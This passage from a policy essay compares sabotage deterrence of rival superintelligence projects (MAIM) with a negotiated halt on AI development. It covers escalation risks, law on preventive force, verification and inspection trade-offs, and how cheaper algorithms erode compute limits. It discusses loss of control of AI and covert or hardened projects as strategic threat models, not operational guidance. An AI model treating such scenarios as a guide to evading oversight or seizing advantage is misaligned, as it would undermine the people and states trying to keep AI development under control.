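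Wildeford and Delaney argue against MAIM by citing the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which threatened a nuclear response to attacks on civilian infrastructure and on the systems that control American nuclear weapons or warn of an enemy launch. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2018) called a nuclear response to attacks on control and warning systems "utterly disproportionate" and concluded that the threat was not credible. The threat could still be dangerous, because a saboteur who dismissed it might take more risks near those systems, and a president who had made it might feel obliged to respond drastically. Mueller thinks some attacks would be too limited to bring a nuclear response, but neither side can be certain where the threshold lies.

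Harm to civilians would increase the pressure to retaliate. A data centre may support hospitals and banks as well as AI research, and the public would probably care more about the deaths than about what the attacker intended. The victim might also retaliate with a different kind of attack. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in March 2026 in response to American and Israeli bombing. The Revolutionary Guard then issued a target list of dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026).

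Retaliation in kind may not be enough to deter sabotage. A state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI industry if its rival lost its industry too, so Mueller expects a leading state to threaten something worse than damage to data centres. He also notes that a state can make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack on them would then be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places to limit the harm, but a government that cared more about preventing an attack than about surviving one might ignore this advice.

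Bad intelligence can quickly bring armed forces close to a clash. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about an incident that spring. An American Special Operations analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. People can inspect a ship's cargo, so a claim about it is easier to check than a claim that AI systems in a foreign laboratory have started doing research by themselves.

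Secrecy also makes a crisis harder to settle through negotiation. Fearon describes how Russian leaders underrated Japan's forces before the two countries went to war in 1904. Japan could not correct this mistake without revealing how it planned to win. A state with hidden access to a rival's data centres has a similar problem, because proving that it can disable them would show the rival what to repair. If the rival takes the threat for a bluff and continues, the state must carry it out or back down.

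Small risks also add up when states repeat them. If each act of sabotage had a 2% chance of leading to war, independently of the others, the chance that ten of them would do so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%,

and for thirty it is 45%. Nobody knows the true figure for a single attack, but a standoff that needed frequent sabotage would be dangerous even if each attack seemed fairly safe.

### Is the threat to blame, or the race?

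Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in their RAND commentary that MAIM would make these dangers worse. Neither side could be sure when a rival's project had become critical, so each would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia. This could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase from a passage that Mazarr quotes.

Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence stable, because both sides would threaten to strike first. He believes neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The second objection is a good one against attacking a whole industry, but it is weaker against a cyberattack or a strike on one exceptionally large data centre.

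Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that these dangers exist in any race for superintelligence, where "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. On their view, a declared escalation ladder would be an improvement, because each side would know what alarmed the other most and could expect mild responses before severe ones.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives this reply some independent support in the Perry World House collection. He lists pre-emptive war among the likely crises of unrestrained AI competition, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to one another and do serious harm before people can intervene. A ladder would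 not help much against that, because it depends on leaders having time to interpret each step.

In Fearon's terms, a ladder deals with missing information. A government that knew its rival's ladder might recognise a small act of sabotage as a warning about AI rather than the start of a war. But governments can bluff about their red lines, and one that had announced a series of steps might feel pressure to take the next one to protect its reputation. A ladder also does not solve the commitment problem, because that would require sabotage that works well enough to stop power from shifting.

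The reply is therefore convincing against someone who would let the race continue without rules, but less so if MAIM would lead governments to plan attacks they are not yet seriously considering. Mazarr prefers that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and protect its own. He concedes that trust is too low for promises alone. Protecting the projects makes sense if superintelligence arrives gradually, because it would make an attack less tempting. If superintelligence arrives suddenly, however, protection would shelter the project that other states most feared.

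### When would a halt end in force?

A halt deals with the commitment problem more directly, since nobody gains a decisive lead in AI while everyone complies. But it still needs a way to handle those who do not comply, and MIRI's draft permits attacks on their projects as a last resort. The risk that such an attack would lead to a wider war would depend mostly on the target.

| Target | How force might arise | Risk of a wider war |
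|---|---|---|
| A small member that cheats | Inspections and sanctions fail, and other members attack the site | Fairly low, unless a great power protects it |
| A small country outside the halt | It gathers forbidden chips and refuses to stop | Fairly low, with the same exception |
| A nuclear power outside the halt | It starts a large project of its own | High |
| The United States or China | One suspects the other, which blocks an inspection | Very high |

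Attacks on small countries should be rare while a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and members refuse to supply outsiders. Nuclear powers would be harder to stop. Russia, for example, would not be a founding member under MIRI's draft, and it might not want to join a halt run by the United States and China. If it built a large project, members would have to choose between attacking the project and tolerating it, as a state would under MAIM. Fearon points out that even North Korea's small nuclear force makes it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries. Members might therefore tolerate a nuclear-armed country's project, which would avoid a war but could destroy the halt.

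A halt allows more steps between suspicion and attack. The accused member can explain itself and admit inspectors, and the others can try sanctions before they consider a strike. By the earlier arithmetic, a strike with a 10% chance of starting a war is about as dangerous as five acts of sabotage at 2% each. A halt that needed force once in a generation could be safer than a standoff with sabotage every year, even though its one attack would be much more serious. That advantage would shrink if members often accused one another and fought over the results.

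Brundage also argues that a coalition enforcing an agreement can cite clear standards that the target has broken, whereas a state that pre-empts acts partly because no such standards exist. Brundage would support the standards with responses ranging from trade restrictions to military action in extreme cases, and with rewards for compliance. If the coalition attacks, the target may still feel wronged, but other countries would more easily see why the attack had happened and what would end it.

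Enforcers can abuse even clear rules. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had found no sign that it had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, arguing that Iraq had broken its obligations to disarm. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. A halt would create similar obligations for many more countries. A powerful member that wanted a war for other reasons could cite those obligations to justify it, and inspectors could do little to stop that member.

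MIRI's draft is meant to limit retaliation by having members promise to tolerate an attack that follows the draft's rules. Fearon's reasoning applies to this promise too, because a government may no longer want to keep it once its data centre has been attacked. A small state might have to keep it anyway, but China or the United States could choose to retaliate.

### What the law allows

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that might arise later. Mueller's summary is that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned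 the attack.

Sabotage of a superintelligence project looks more like prevention. Training an AI is not an armed attack, and its owner may have no plan to attack anyone. Governments might accept Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that sabotage is self-defence against a bid for total dominance, but that would require a much broader reading of the present rule. The argument also applies poorly to loss of control, since a developer that loses control of an AI did not intend an attack.

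The steps on the escalation ladder differ in legal status. Spying is not a use of force, and a brief disruption of a data centre probably does not amount to an armed attack. Malware that destroys equipment is harder to classify. Legal experts convened by a NATO-backed cyber defence centre agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. This matters for escalation because the victim of an armed attack may lawfully respond with force.

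A treaty would change the answer mainly for its members, who could consent in advance to some kinds of enforcement. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, already allows it to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. But the UN Charter overrides other treaties, so lawyers would probably dispute a clause that let members bomb one another without the Security Council's approval, especially if the target had withdrawn its consent.

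Countries outside the treaty would not have consented to its terms, so attacking one would raise much the same legal problem as a maiming attack unless the Security Council authorised it. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto authorisation, so it would be most realistic against a small state without a powerful ally. Legal approval might persuade other governments to help enforce the halt peacefully and to stay out of any fighting, but it would not make an attack safe.

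### How MIRI compares the risks

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher rated four broad scenarios, including a halt and a "threat of sabotage" similar to MAIM. In their table, "harmful lock-in" means lasting bad conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | War | Loss of control | Misuse | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |
| Threat of sabotage | High | Middling | Low | Middling |
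| American national project | High | High | Low | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | Middling | High | High | Middling |

The ratings partly support Hendrycks and Khoja. An American race for superintelligence is rated as carrying the same risk of war as sabotage and a higher risk of loss of control, so a country choosing between the two would do better with sabotage. The risk of war is rated lower under light regulation, but Barnett and Scher do not expect it to last once AI becomes strategically important.

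These judgements come from two researchers at MIRI, which favours a halt, and rest on their own analysis. The Perry World House essays are more independent, but they do not simply confirm the ranking. The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, which gives reason to doubt that governments could achieve MIRI's kind of halt. Mueller's advice counts more directly against MAIM. He warns states against secret preventive attacks on a serious rival unless they are confident that the attack is worthwhile and are ready for it to be exposed or to escalate.

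MIRI seems right to rate war as less likely under a halt than under sabotage deterrence, provided the great powers have joined the halt and are complying with it. The gap between its ratings of "low" and "high" may be too wide, because attacking a nuclear-armed violator would be about as dangerous under either strategy. The low rating also applies only once states have agreed to stop. AI development could continue during the negotiations, and a state that expected them to fail would still have the reason Fearon gives for attacking before its rival's lead grew.

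## Which strategy needs less trust?

Washington and Beijing trust each other very little, and supporters of each strategy say that theirs can work anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM would steady the rivalry "without lengthy treaty negotiations". Scher and colleagues also assume low trust, and rely on verification to make up for it.

A state needs trust wherever it depends on something it cannot check or control, and that includes much more than a rival's honesty.

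| What a state relies on | MAIM without agreements | MAIM with its stabilising measures | Negotiated halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's compliance | Very little | Somewhat, since the rival must not harden its projects | Somewhat, mainly at secret sites |
| Its own intelligence | Heavily | Less, if inspectors help | Less, mainly to find hidden chips |
| The rival reading its signals correctly | Heavily | Less, if talks go well | Little, until a serious dispute |
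| Inspectors not spying | Not at all | Heavily | Heavily |
| A leading state not using its lead | Only if sabotage fails | Only if sabotage fails | Only if the halt ends or breaks down |

MAIM without agreements needs the least trust in a rival's promises, but the most in one's own spies and in the rival's judgement during a crisis. A halt mostly reverses this. MAIM with all its stabilising measures needs nearly as much trust as a halt.

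### Can MAIM do without a treaty?

In its simplest form, MAIM does not depend on promises, which is an advantage because there is no agreement for anyone to break. If Beijing announced that it had no superintelligence project, Washington would go on spying and preparing to sabotage one.

But under sabotage deterrence, each government would have to decide from its own sources whether a rival had started a recursion, and Arnold doubts that those sources are good enough. No inspectors would be there to correct mistakes. An attacker would also have to trust an angry victim to recognise the sabotage as a limited warning.

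The stabilising measures are meant to reduce these dangers, but most of them need the rival's cooperation. A government can publish an escalation ladder, but it needs talks to find out how its rival has understood it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want formal understandings against hardening, which would amount to arms control. They also mention "joint off-switches" for disabling projects multilaterally. A state would presumably have to let foreigners share control of a device that could shut down its data centres.

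As MIRI describes MAIM, a state limits its own dangerous AI development and uses the threat of sabotage to make rivals do the same. The rivals then have to believe that the state's limits are real, which is the problem inspectors are supposed to solve under a halt.

An understanding not to harden data centres would be especially awkward to check. Inspectors would have to study a data centre's defences to confirm that they were weak, and their report would describe the weak points. MAIM calls for states to accept this kind of exposure, but a rival could use the same report in a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with superintelligence. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller adds that American AI would be hard to make vulnerable enough to reassure China, even if the United States tried, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

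MAIM can therefore do without a treaty only in the version its own supporters consider least stable. Their best reply comes from Hendrycks and Khoja, who think states can begin with threats and add verification later, whereas a halt needs inspectors almost from the start. That may make MAIM easier to begin, but it does not make the finished arrangement less demanding.

### Can verification replace trust?

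*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that, in principle, a state can sign an agreement with a rival whose intentions it thinks are hostile, if monitoring is good enough to expose cheating at once.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving aside the cost of cheating and any preference for earlier rewards, cheating does not pay if

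[a + d × (1 − a)] × R ≥ a × G

where a is the chance that cheating succeeds before the next check, and d is the chance that the check exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R and G are how much better off the state would be from complying and from succeeding, each compared with getting caught. The part in square brackets is the total chance that the cheating comes to light, because in the model success reveals it too.

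Suppose that G is three times R. The detection rate a treaty needs then depends on how fast a cheat can succeed.

| Chance of success before the next check | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 86% |

Imperfect inspections may be enough if a secret project would take years, but not if it could finish within a few weeks. More frequent inspections would help by giving a cheater less time between them.

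The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a treaty, so signing would not have weakened it. That reasoning may not fully apply to a halt on AI. A country that had broken up its research teams and stopped making advanced chips would respond more slowly than one that had never stopped, so it would still be at risk if its rival cheated.

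A treaty also depends on governments acting on what the inspectors find. A paper from the American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront opponents who break arms control agreements, and keeps observing the terms long after they have stopped. On this view, Americans who doubt a treaty with China should worry about whether their own government would respond to violations, as well as whether China would comply. This is plausible, but it hardly favours MAIM, because a government unwilling to accuse a rival of cheating is unlikely to sabotage its data centres.

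Another article from the same think tank, NIPP (2026), says that China is behind in AI and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. If so, the United States should insist on inspections before it slows down. The article also argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, does not suit arms control, in which states count weapons and cap their number. But it lists compute and chip factories among the things countries are really competing over, and states would count those under a halt.

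### Why a state might fear inspectors

Even if verification can replace trust, states rarely agree to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, there will be no deal, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

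Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, who wanted access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security office that had hidden the weapons and also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but Saddam was largely trying to protect his own life.

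Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for a different reason. Its stocks of war material had run so low that ministers feared what France would conclude if it saw "the bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit large warships, because these took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards without anyone's permission. They could not limit aircraft, because factories making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

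Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Cold War negotiations. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries. This suggests that the problem is common, though it does not prove that fear of inspectors caused all of that build-up.

### The same information serves inspectors and saboteurs

Inspecting a data centre to verify a halt could also help someone sabotage it. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, how they are connected and what they are running. A saboteur would want to know much the same, along with how the site gets its power and who has access to it. Regular visitors could hardly avoid learning those details too, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first.

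States would probably be more reluctant to allow inspections under MAIM than under a halt, because the state asking to inspect has also threatened to attack. Like the United States in Iraq, it would be seeking access to places it might later try to disable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to allow inspections, but it also gives the rival a good reason to refuse. A halt would not remove the fear of attack, since MIRI's draft allows attacks as a last resort, but its members would at least have agreed not to use force while everyone complied.

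How much a state would lose from inspections also depends on what its rivals already know. If Chinese spies can read most of what American AI companies write, as Hendrycks believes, Chinese inspectors might add little risk. China would give up more, because its laboratories are harder to infiltrate and its government is more secretive in general. Beijing may therefore resist inspections even if it has nothing forbidden to hide, and Washington could easily mistake that resistance for evidence of cheating, as it did with Iraq.

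Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic about inspecting AI at all. In an essay for Perry World House, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors of an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, and could learn both commercial and military secrets, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's army.

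This is a strong argument against a treaty that would allow civilian AI and ban military AI, because inspectors would have to tell them apart. It is weaker against a halt, which would limit large training runs whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the years between the world wars. The great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to distinguish a tractor factory from a tank factory. The ban would have been easy to verify but ruinously expensive. A halt involves a similar trade-off, but the world would give up less because people could keep using existing AI. It would still lose useful systems, partly because inspectors could not safely separate them from dangerous ones.

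Vaynman and Volpe prefer an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. They might, for example, give military AI special hardware or a digital watermark. This could make ordinary arms control easier, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the first country to develop AGI would not gain an overwhelming advantage. Supporters of a halt and of MAIM think it might, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that if it did, the temptation to cheat could be too great for any agreement to work.

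### Checks that reveal less

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in the 1980s while negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The negotiators settled for narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the checks good enough and signed the treaty in 1987.

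The AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would work on the same principle. So would checks on the speed of connections between chips, which inspectors could carry out without reading any code.

Such methods protect algorithms better than they protect buildings. An inspector who learns only "yes" or "no" about the software may still have walked through the site. This may not matter much for the largest data centres, because satellites can already photograph them and companies often announce where they are. Physical access matters more for military computers and for small sites that a rival did not know about. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors close access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice because a deal with full access might have been too dangerous for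 Iran to accept. A halt might need similar exceptions, though a military base can also house many chips.

States could instead use a neutral body that tells each government only whether the other is complying. Both would have to believe that the body was impartial and that neither side's spies had infiltrated it. Iraq had good reason to doubt this about its weapons inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would share everything it learns with American and Chinese intelligence. Neither country would then have to trust a neutral body, but each would expose much more to its main rival. If fear of inspectors were the main obstacle to signing, this sharing rule would probably be the part to change.

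### Could a leading state promise restraint?

A government might accept a rival's superintelligence if it were sure the rival would never use it to conquer or subjugate other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja think such confidence is impossible. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could give a rival some of that confidence. They are more hopeful, but only for cases where the rival of the United States is uncertain about what AI will make possible.

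A simplified version of their model shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose a rival can stop the American project by starting a war, and American domination would be five times as bad for the rival as the war. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. For domination to happen, AI has to make it possible, and the United States has to get there first and want to use its advantage.

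| Chance that AI makes domination possible | Chance that the United States gets there first | Highest chance of American aggression the rival would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% | Any |

In the first row, the United States would have to convince its rival that it was at least 75% likely to show restraint, compared with 20% in the third. These numbers are illustrative and assume that an attack would always work. A less reliable attack would be less tempting, so the rival would need less reassurance.

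Promises alone would not create much trust, because an aggressive government would make the same ones as a peaceful government. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, meaning acts that a state would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing. Patell and Guest find that spending money in advance, one possible signal, works badly here because an aggressive state would willingly spend as much as a peaceful one. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack, since it expects to dominate the world afterwards.

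A public promise is somewhat better, because breaking it would damage a government's reputation. In the model, the promise restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. It is hard to see who could impose a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the country seemed to benefit, and other governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

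A state's promises about how it will behave after gaining a decisive lead are weak for two reasons. Power changes what a state can get away with, so a fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Governments also change. A rival might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what unlimited power would do to either of them. However, in *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book summarised by New Books Network, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. So a new government may be a good one to negotiate with, even if nobody can be sure that its successors will keep the bargain.

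The most promising signal in Patell and Guest's study is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Mueller observes that rewards work best when they continue as long as a state behaves well, as access to the chips would. But an aggressive superpower might take the chips back by force, and nobody knows how many would be enough. Patell and Guest suggest that valuable historical artefacts might be a better deposit in some respects, because AI could not make them more plentiful.

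They also list more ordinary measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more say over first strikes. They think each would be weak alone but that several together might reassure a rival that was already uncertain. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were close. Rivals would also judge American companies, not just the government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by the private company Google DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

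The strongest assurance would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refused to help with it no matter who gave the order. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests that reliably. Even if they could, a rival would need proof that nobody had altered the systems it knew about and that no secret systems lacked the safeguard. The rival might have to track large amounts of compute across the United States to rule out a hidden data centre. If the United States were willing to admit inspectors on that scale, it could use many of the same inspections to prove that it was keeping to a halt.

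## How long could each strategy last as AI becomes cheaper to build?

Inspectors and saboteurs both rely on frontier AI needing thousands of specialised chips in large buildings. Inspectors can count the chips, and saboteurs can disable them. Both jobs get harder as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs and as factories produce more chips. A project would also be harder to find or stop if its owner spread the training over many sites, hid the sites or fortified them.

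### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

MIRI takes its threefold yearly gain in efficiency from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, based on the combined results of 38 tests, which it used to place 179 models on one scale of capability.

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows, does what would have taken

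10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP

at the start. After five years at threefold, that is about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At sixfold, it is about 7.8 × 10²⁷. The table turns the question round and shows how long the limit would last if research continued at full speed.

| FLOP that superintelligence would take with the methods available at the start | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, at threefold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 4.2 | 2.6 |
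| 10²⁸ | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 10³⁰ | 12.6 | 7.7 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but none of them gives the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might need.

The limit on unregistered chips would also eventually stop working. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster inspectors must monitor shrinks as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled each year, about five H100s could do the work of today's 16 after one year, and less than one could after three. If it improved sixfold each year, less than one would be enough after two years.

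### Is progress speeding up?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute. The best of these models therefore used at most about 100 times as much compute as MIRI's limit allows. At the rates above, a training run within the limit could match them in roughly two and a half to four years. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so controlling chips remains sensible.

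OpenAI's figures suggest that loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, began falling faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If better algorithms caused most of this acceleration and it continues, even the sixfold rate may be too low.

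Progress may not continue at the pace of this jump. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump was mostly catching up. METR has also noted that two broad measures of capability show no matching break in their trends, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also falls when developers use more chips, so the loss figures cannot show how much cheaper training has become. They give reason to doubt that a halt could rely on slow, steady progress, but they don't establish a new rate of progress.

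### Do small projects benefit as much as large ones?

The calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of computation in a run of any size. Researchers had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the innovations on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as runs get larger, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level.

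Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slower progress at small scale. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

This is good news for a halt, because home computers might stay harmless for much longer than the threefold rate implies. It is less reassuring about the legal limit, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100,000 times as large as the ones Patel and Han tested, and many of the gains that depend on scale have probably appeared by that size.

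*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until its owner has enough compute to use it. A secret team with few chips would then gain little from a better algorithm, but a government with a large hidden data centre would get the full benefit. Large projects also matter most for an intelligence recursion. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects the dependence on scale to slow runaway software improvement only slightly.

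### Why a halt restricts research

If the restrictions on research failed, better algorithms would force members to keep lowering the limits and inspecting smaller clusters. Ordinary home computers might eventually be enough to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. If efficiency improved steadily, members would have time to tighten the rules, but they might learn of a jump only when somebody used it. Approaches to AI other than today's neural networks might need far fewer chips, and a regime built around chips would not catch them.

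How much could restrictions slow this down? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

The model includes compute because researchers need experiments to learn which of their ideas work. The table applies the model to a halt that cuts research compute by 99%, with a starting rate of threefold gains each year.

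| Research labour | Speed of progress compared with before | Time to become 100 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13% | 33 years |
| Cut to a tenth | 3.5% | About 120 years |
| Multiplied by 100, through AI | 160% | 2.6 years |

The exponents are rough, and nobody has tested the model under conditions this far from normal, but the first two rows suggest that a halt could last for decades even if some people evaded the restrictions. In the third row, AI systems do enough research to more than make up for the missing chips. MIRI's draft assumes that existing models cannot do this, and Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is a reason to revisit that assumption before anyone relies on it.

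The restrictions would also have to cover data. Patel and Han's results suggest that better data has contributed more than better models, at least at small scale. Inspectors may find it hard to tell work on training data from ordinary work on search engines or archives.

A limit based on what training achieves would stay effective for longer than one based on FLOP. Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit, because a more efficient run would reach it sooner. But Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability,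 so a treaty that limited only loss would have treated them the same.

### What happens under sabotage deterrence

Sabotage deterrence allows most research, so companies could keep improving their algorithms and building data centres until they came close to a recursion. Much of its appeal is that the world would keep getting better AI. But as algorithms improved, a recursion would take fewer chips each year.

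Suppose a recursion takes a million chips today. Scher and Thiergart thought a satellite search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. If the number needed fell threefold a year, a recursion would fit into a site of that size in less than three years. If it fell sixfold a year, that would take about twenty months. The number might fall more slowly, since a recursion needs chips for experiments as well as for training, but these rates would have to be much too high for it to take decades.

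More chips would also be available. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a constant share of new chips went missing, the missing computing power would grow at the same rate. With a threefold annual gain in efficiency as well, its effective size would grow 7.5-fold a year, or about 24,000-fold in five years. A state would also have to watch more than the leading developers, because Epoch AI estimates that together they use less than half of the world's AI compute. MIRI's draft allows a cap on chip production, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to track chips but let production grow.

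Supporters of MAIM could answer that the great powers' own AI would improve at the same time. These powers could use it to search for hidden projects and defend against what those projects produced, while members of a halt would have only old models to use against a secret project. That is an advantage against a terrorist group or a small state, but less of one against another great power, which would have similar AI and could use it to hide its projects.

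Training a model across many sites would make both strategies harder to carry out. Chips training the same model must repeatedly exchange updates, so developers put them close together on fast connections. If new methods let each group of chips train for longer between exchanges, slower links between distant sites would be good enough. A project could then divide 10,000 chips among 625 sites of 16, each small enough to escape registration under MIRI's draft. The draft bans both this arrangement and research into it, but inspectors would still have to detect that the sites were working together.

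A saboteur would also have difficulty finding the sites, and destroying a tenth of them would delay the project by only about 11%. The sites would still need common software and a steady exchange of data, so spies or hackers might find a weakness that missiles could not exploit. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections by AI could help if AI development becomes less centralised or needs less compute. But states would then have to agree on inspections at a great many sites, most of them harmless.

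### Would hardening work?

Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that burying a frontier data centre would be slow and costly today. They add that a buried centre would be extremely hard to enlarge tenfold later, and that no existing defence can protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. A state that buried its project during an open race would probably fall behind.

But a successful standoff would remove some of that penalty. If every state was holding back from a recursion, a state that spent four years digging a bunker would lose much less ground. It would also need a smaller bunker by the end, because a project would need fewer chips. If the number needed fell threefold a year, a project that takes 100,000 chips at the start would take about 1,200 after four years. Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of several hundred billion dollars is for the world's largest supercomputer,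 and a site with 1,200 chips would cost a tiny fraction of that. Rivals might still notice the construction or recruit an insider, but a small bunker is easier to pass off as something else.

Better software security could matter even more than concrete fortifications. Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to protect all critical computer systems from hacking, though attackers will probably have AI that can break into these systems before defenders finish securing them. MAIM might therefore work best in its early years. If defenders later gained the advantage, spies would learn less and covert sabotage would fail more often.

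States would be left with strikes. At the earlier illustrative risks of war, 2% per act of sabotage and 10% per strike, five cyberattacks would carry a total risk of about 10%, and five strikes about 41%. A project scattered over many sites might need far more than five. Governments would be less willing to carry out a threat that risky, and a rival that understood this would be harder to deter.

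### How much time does each strategy need?

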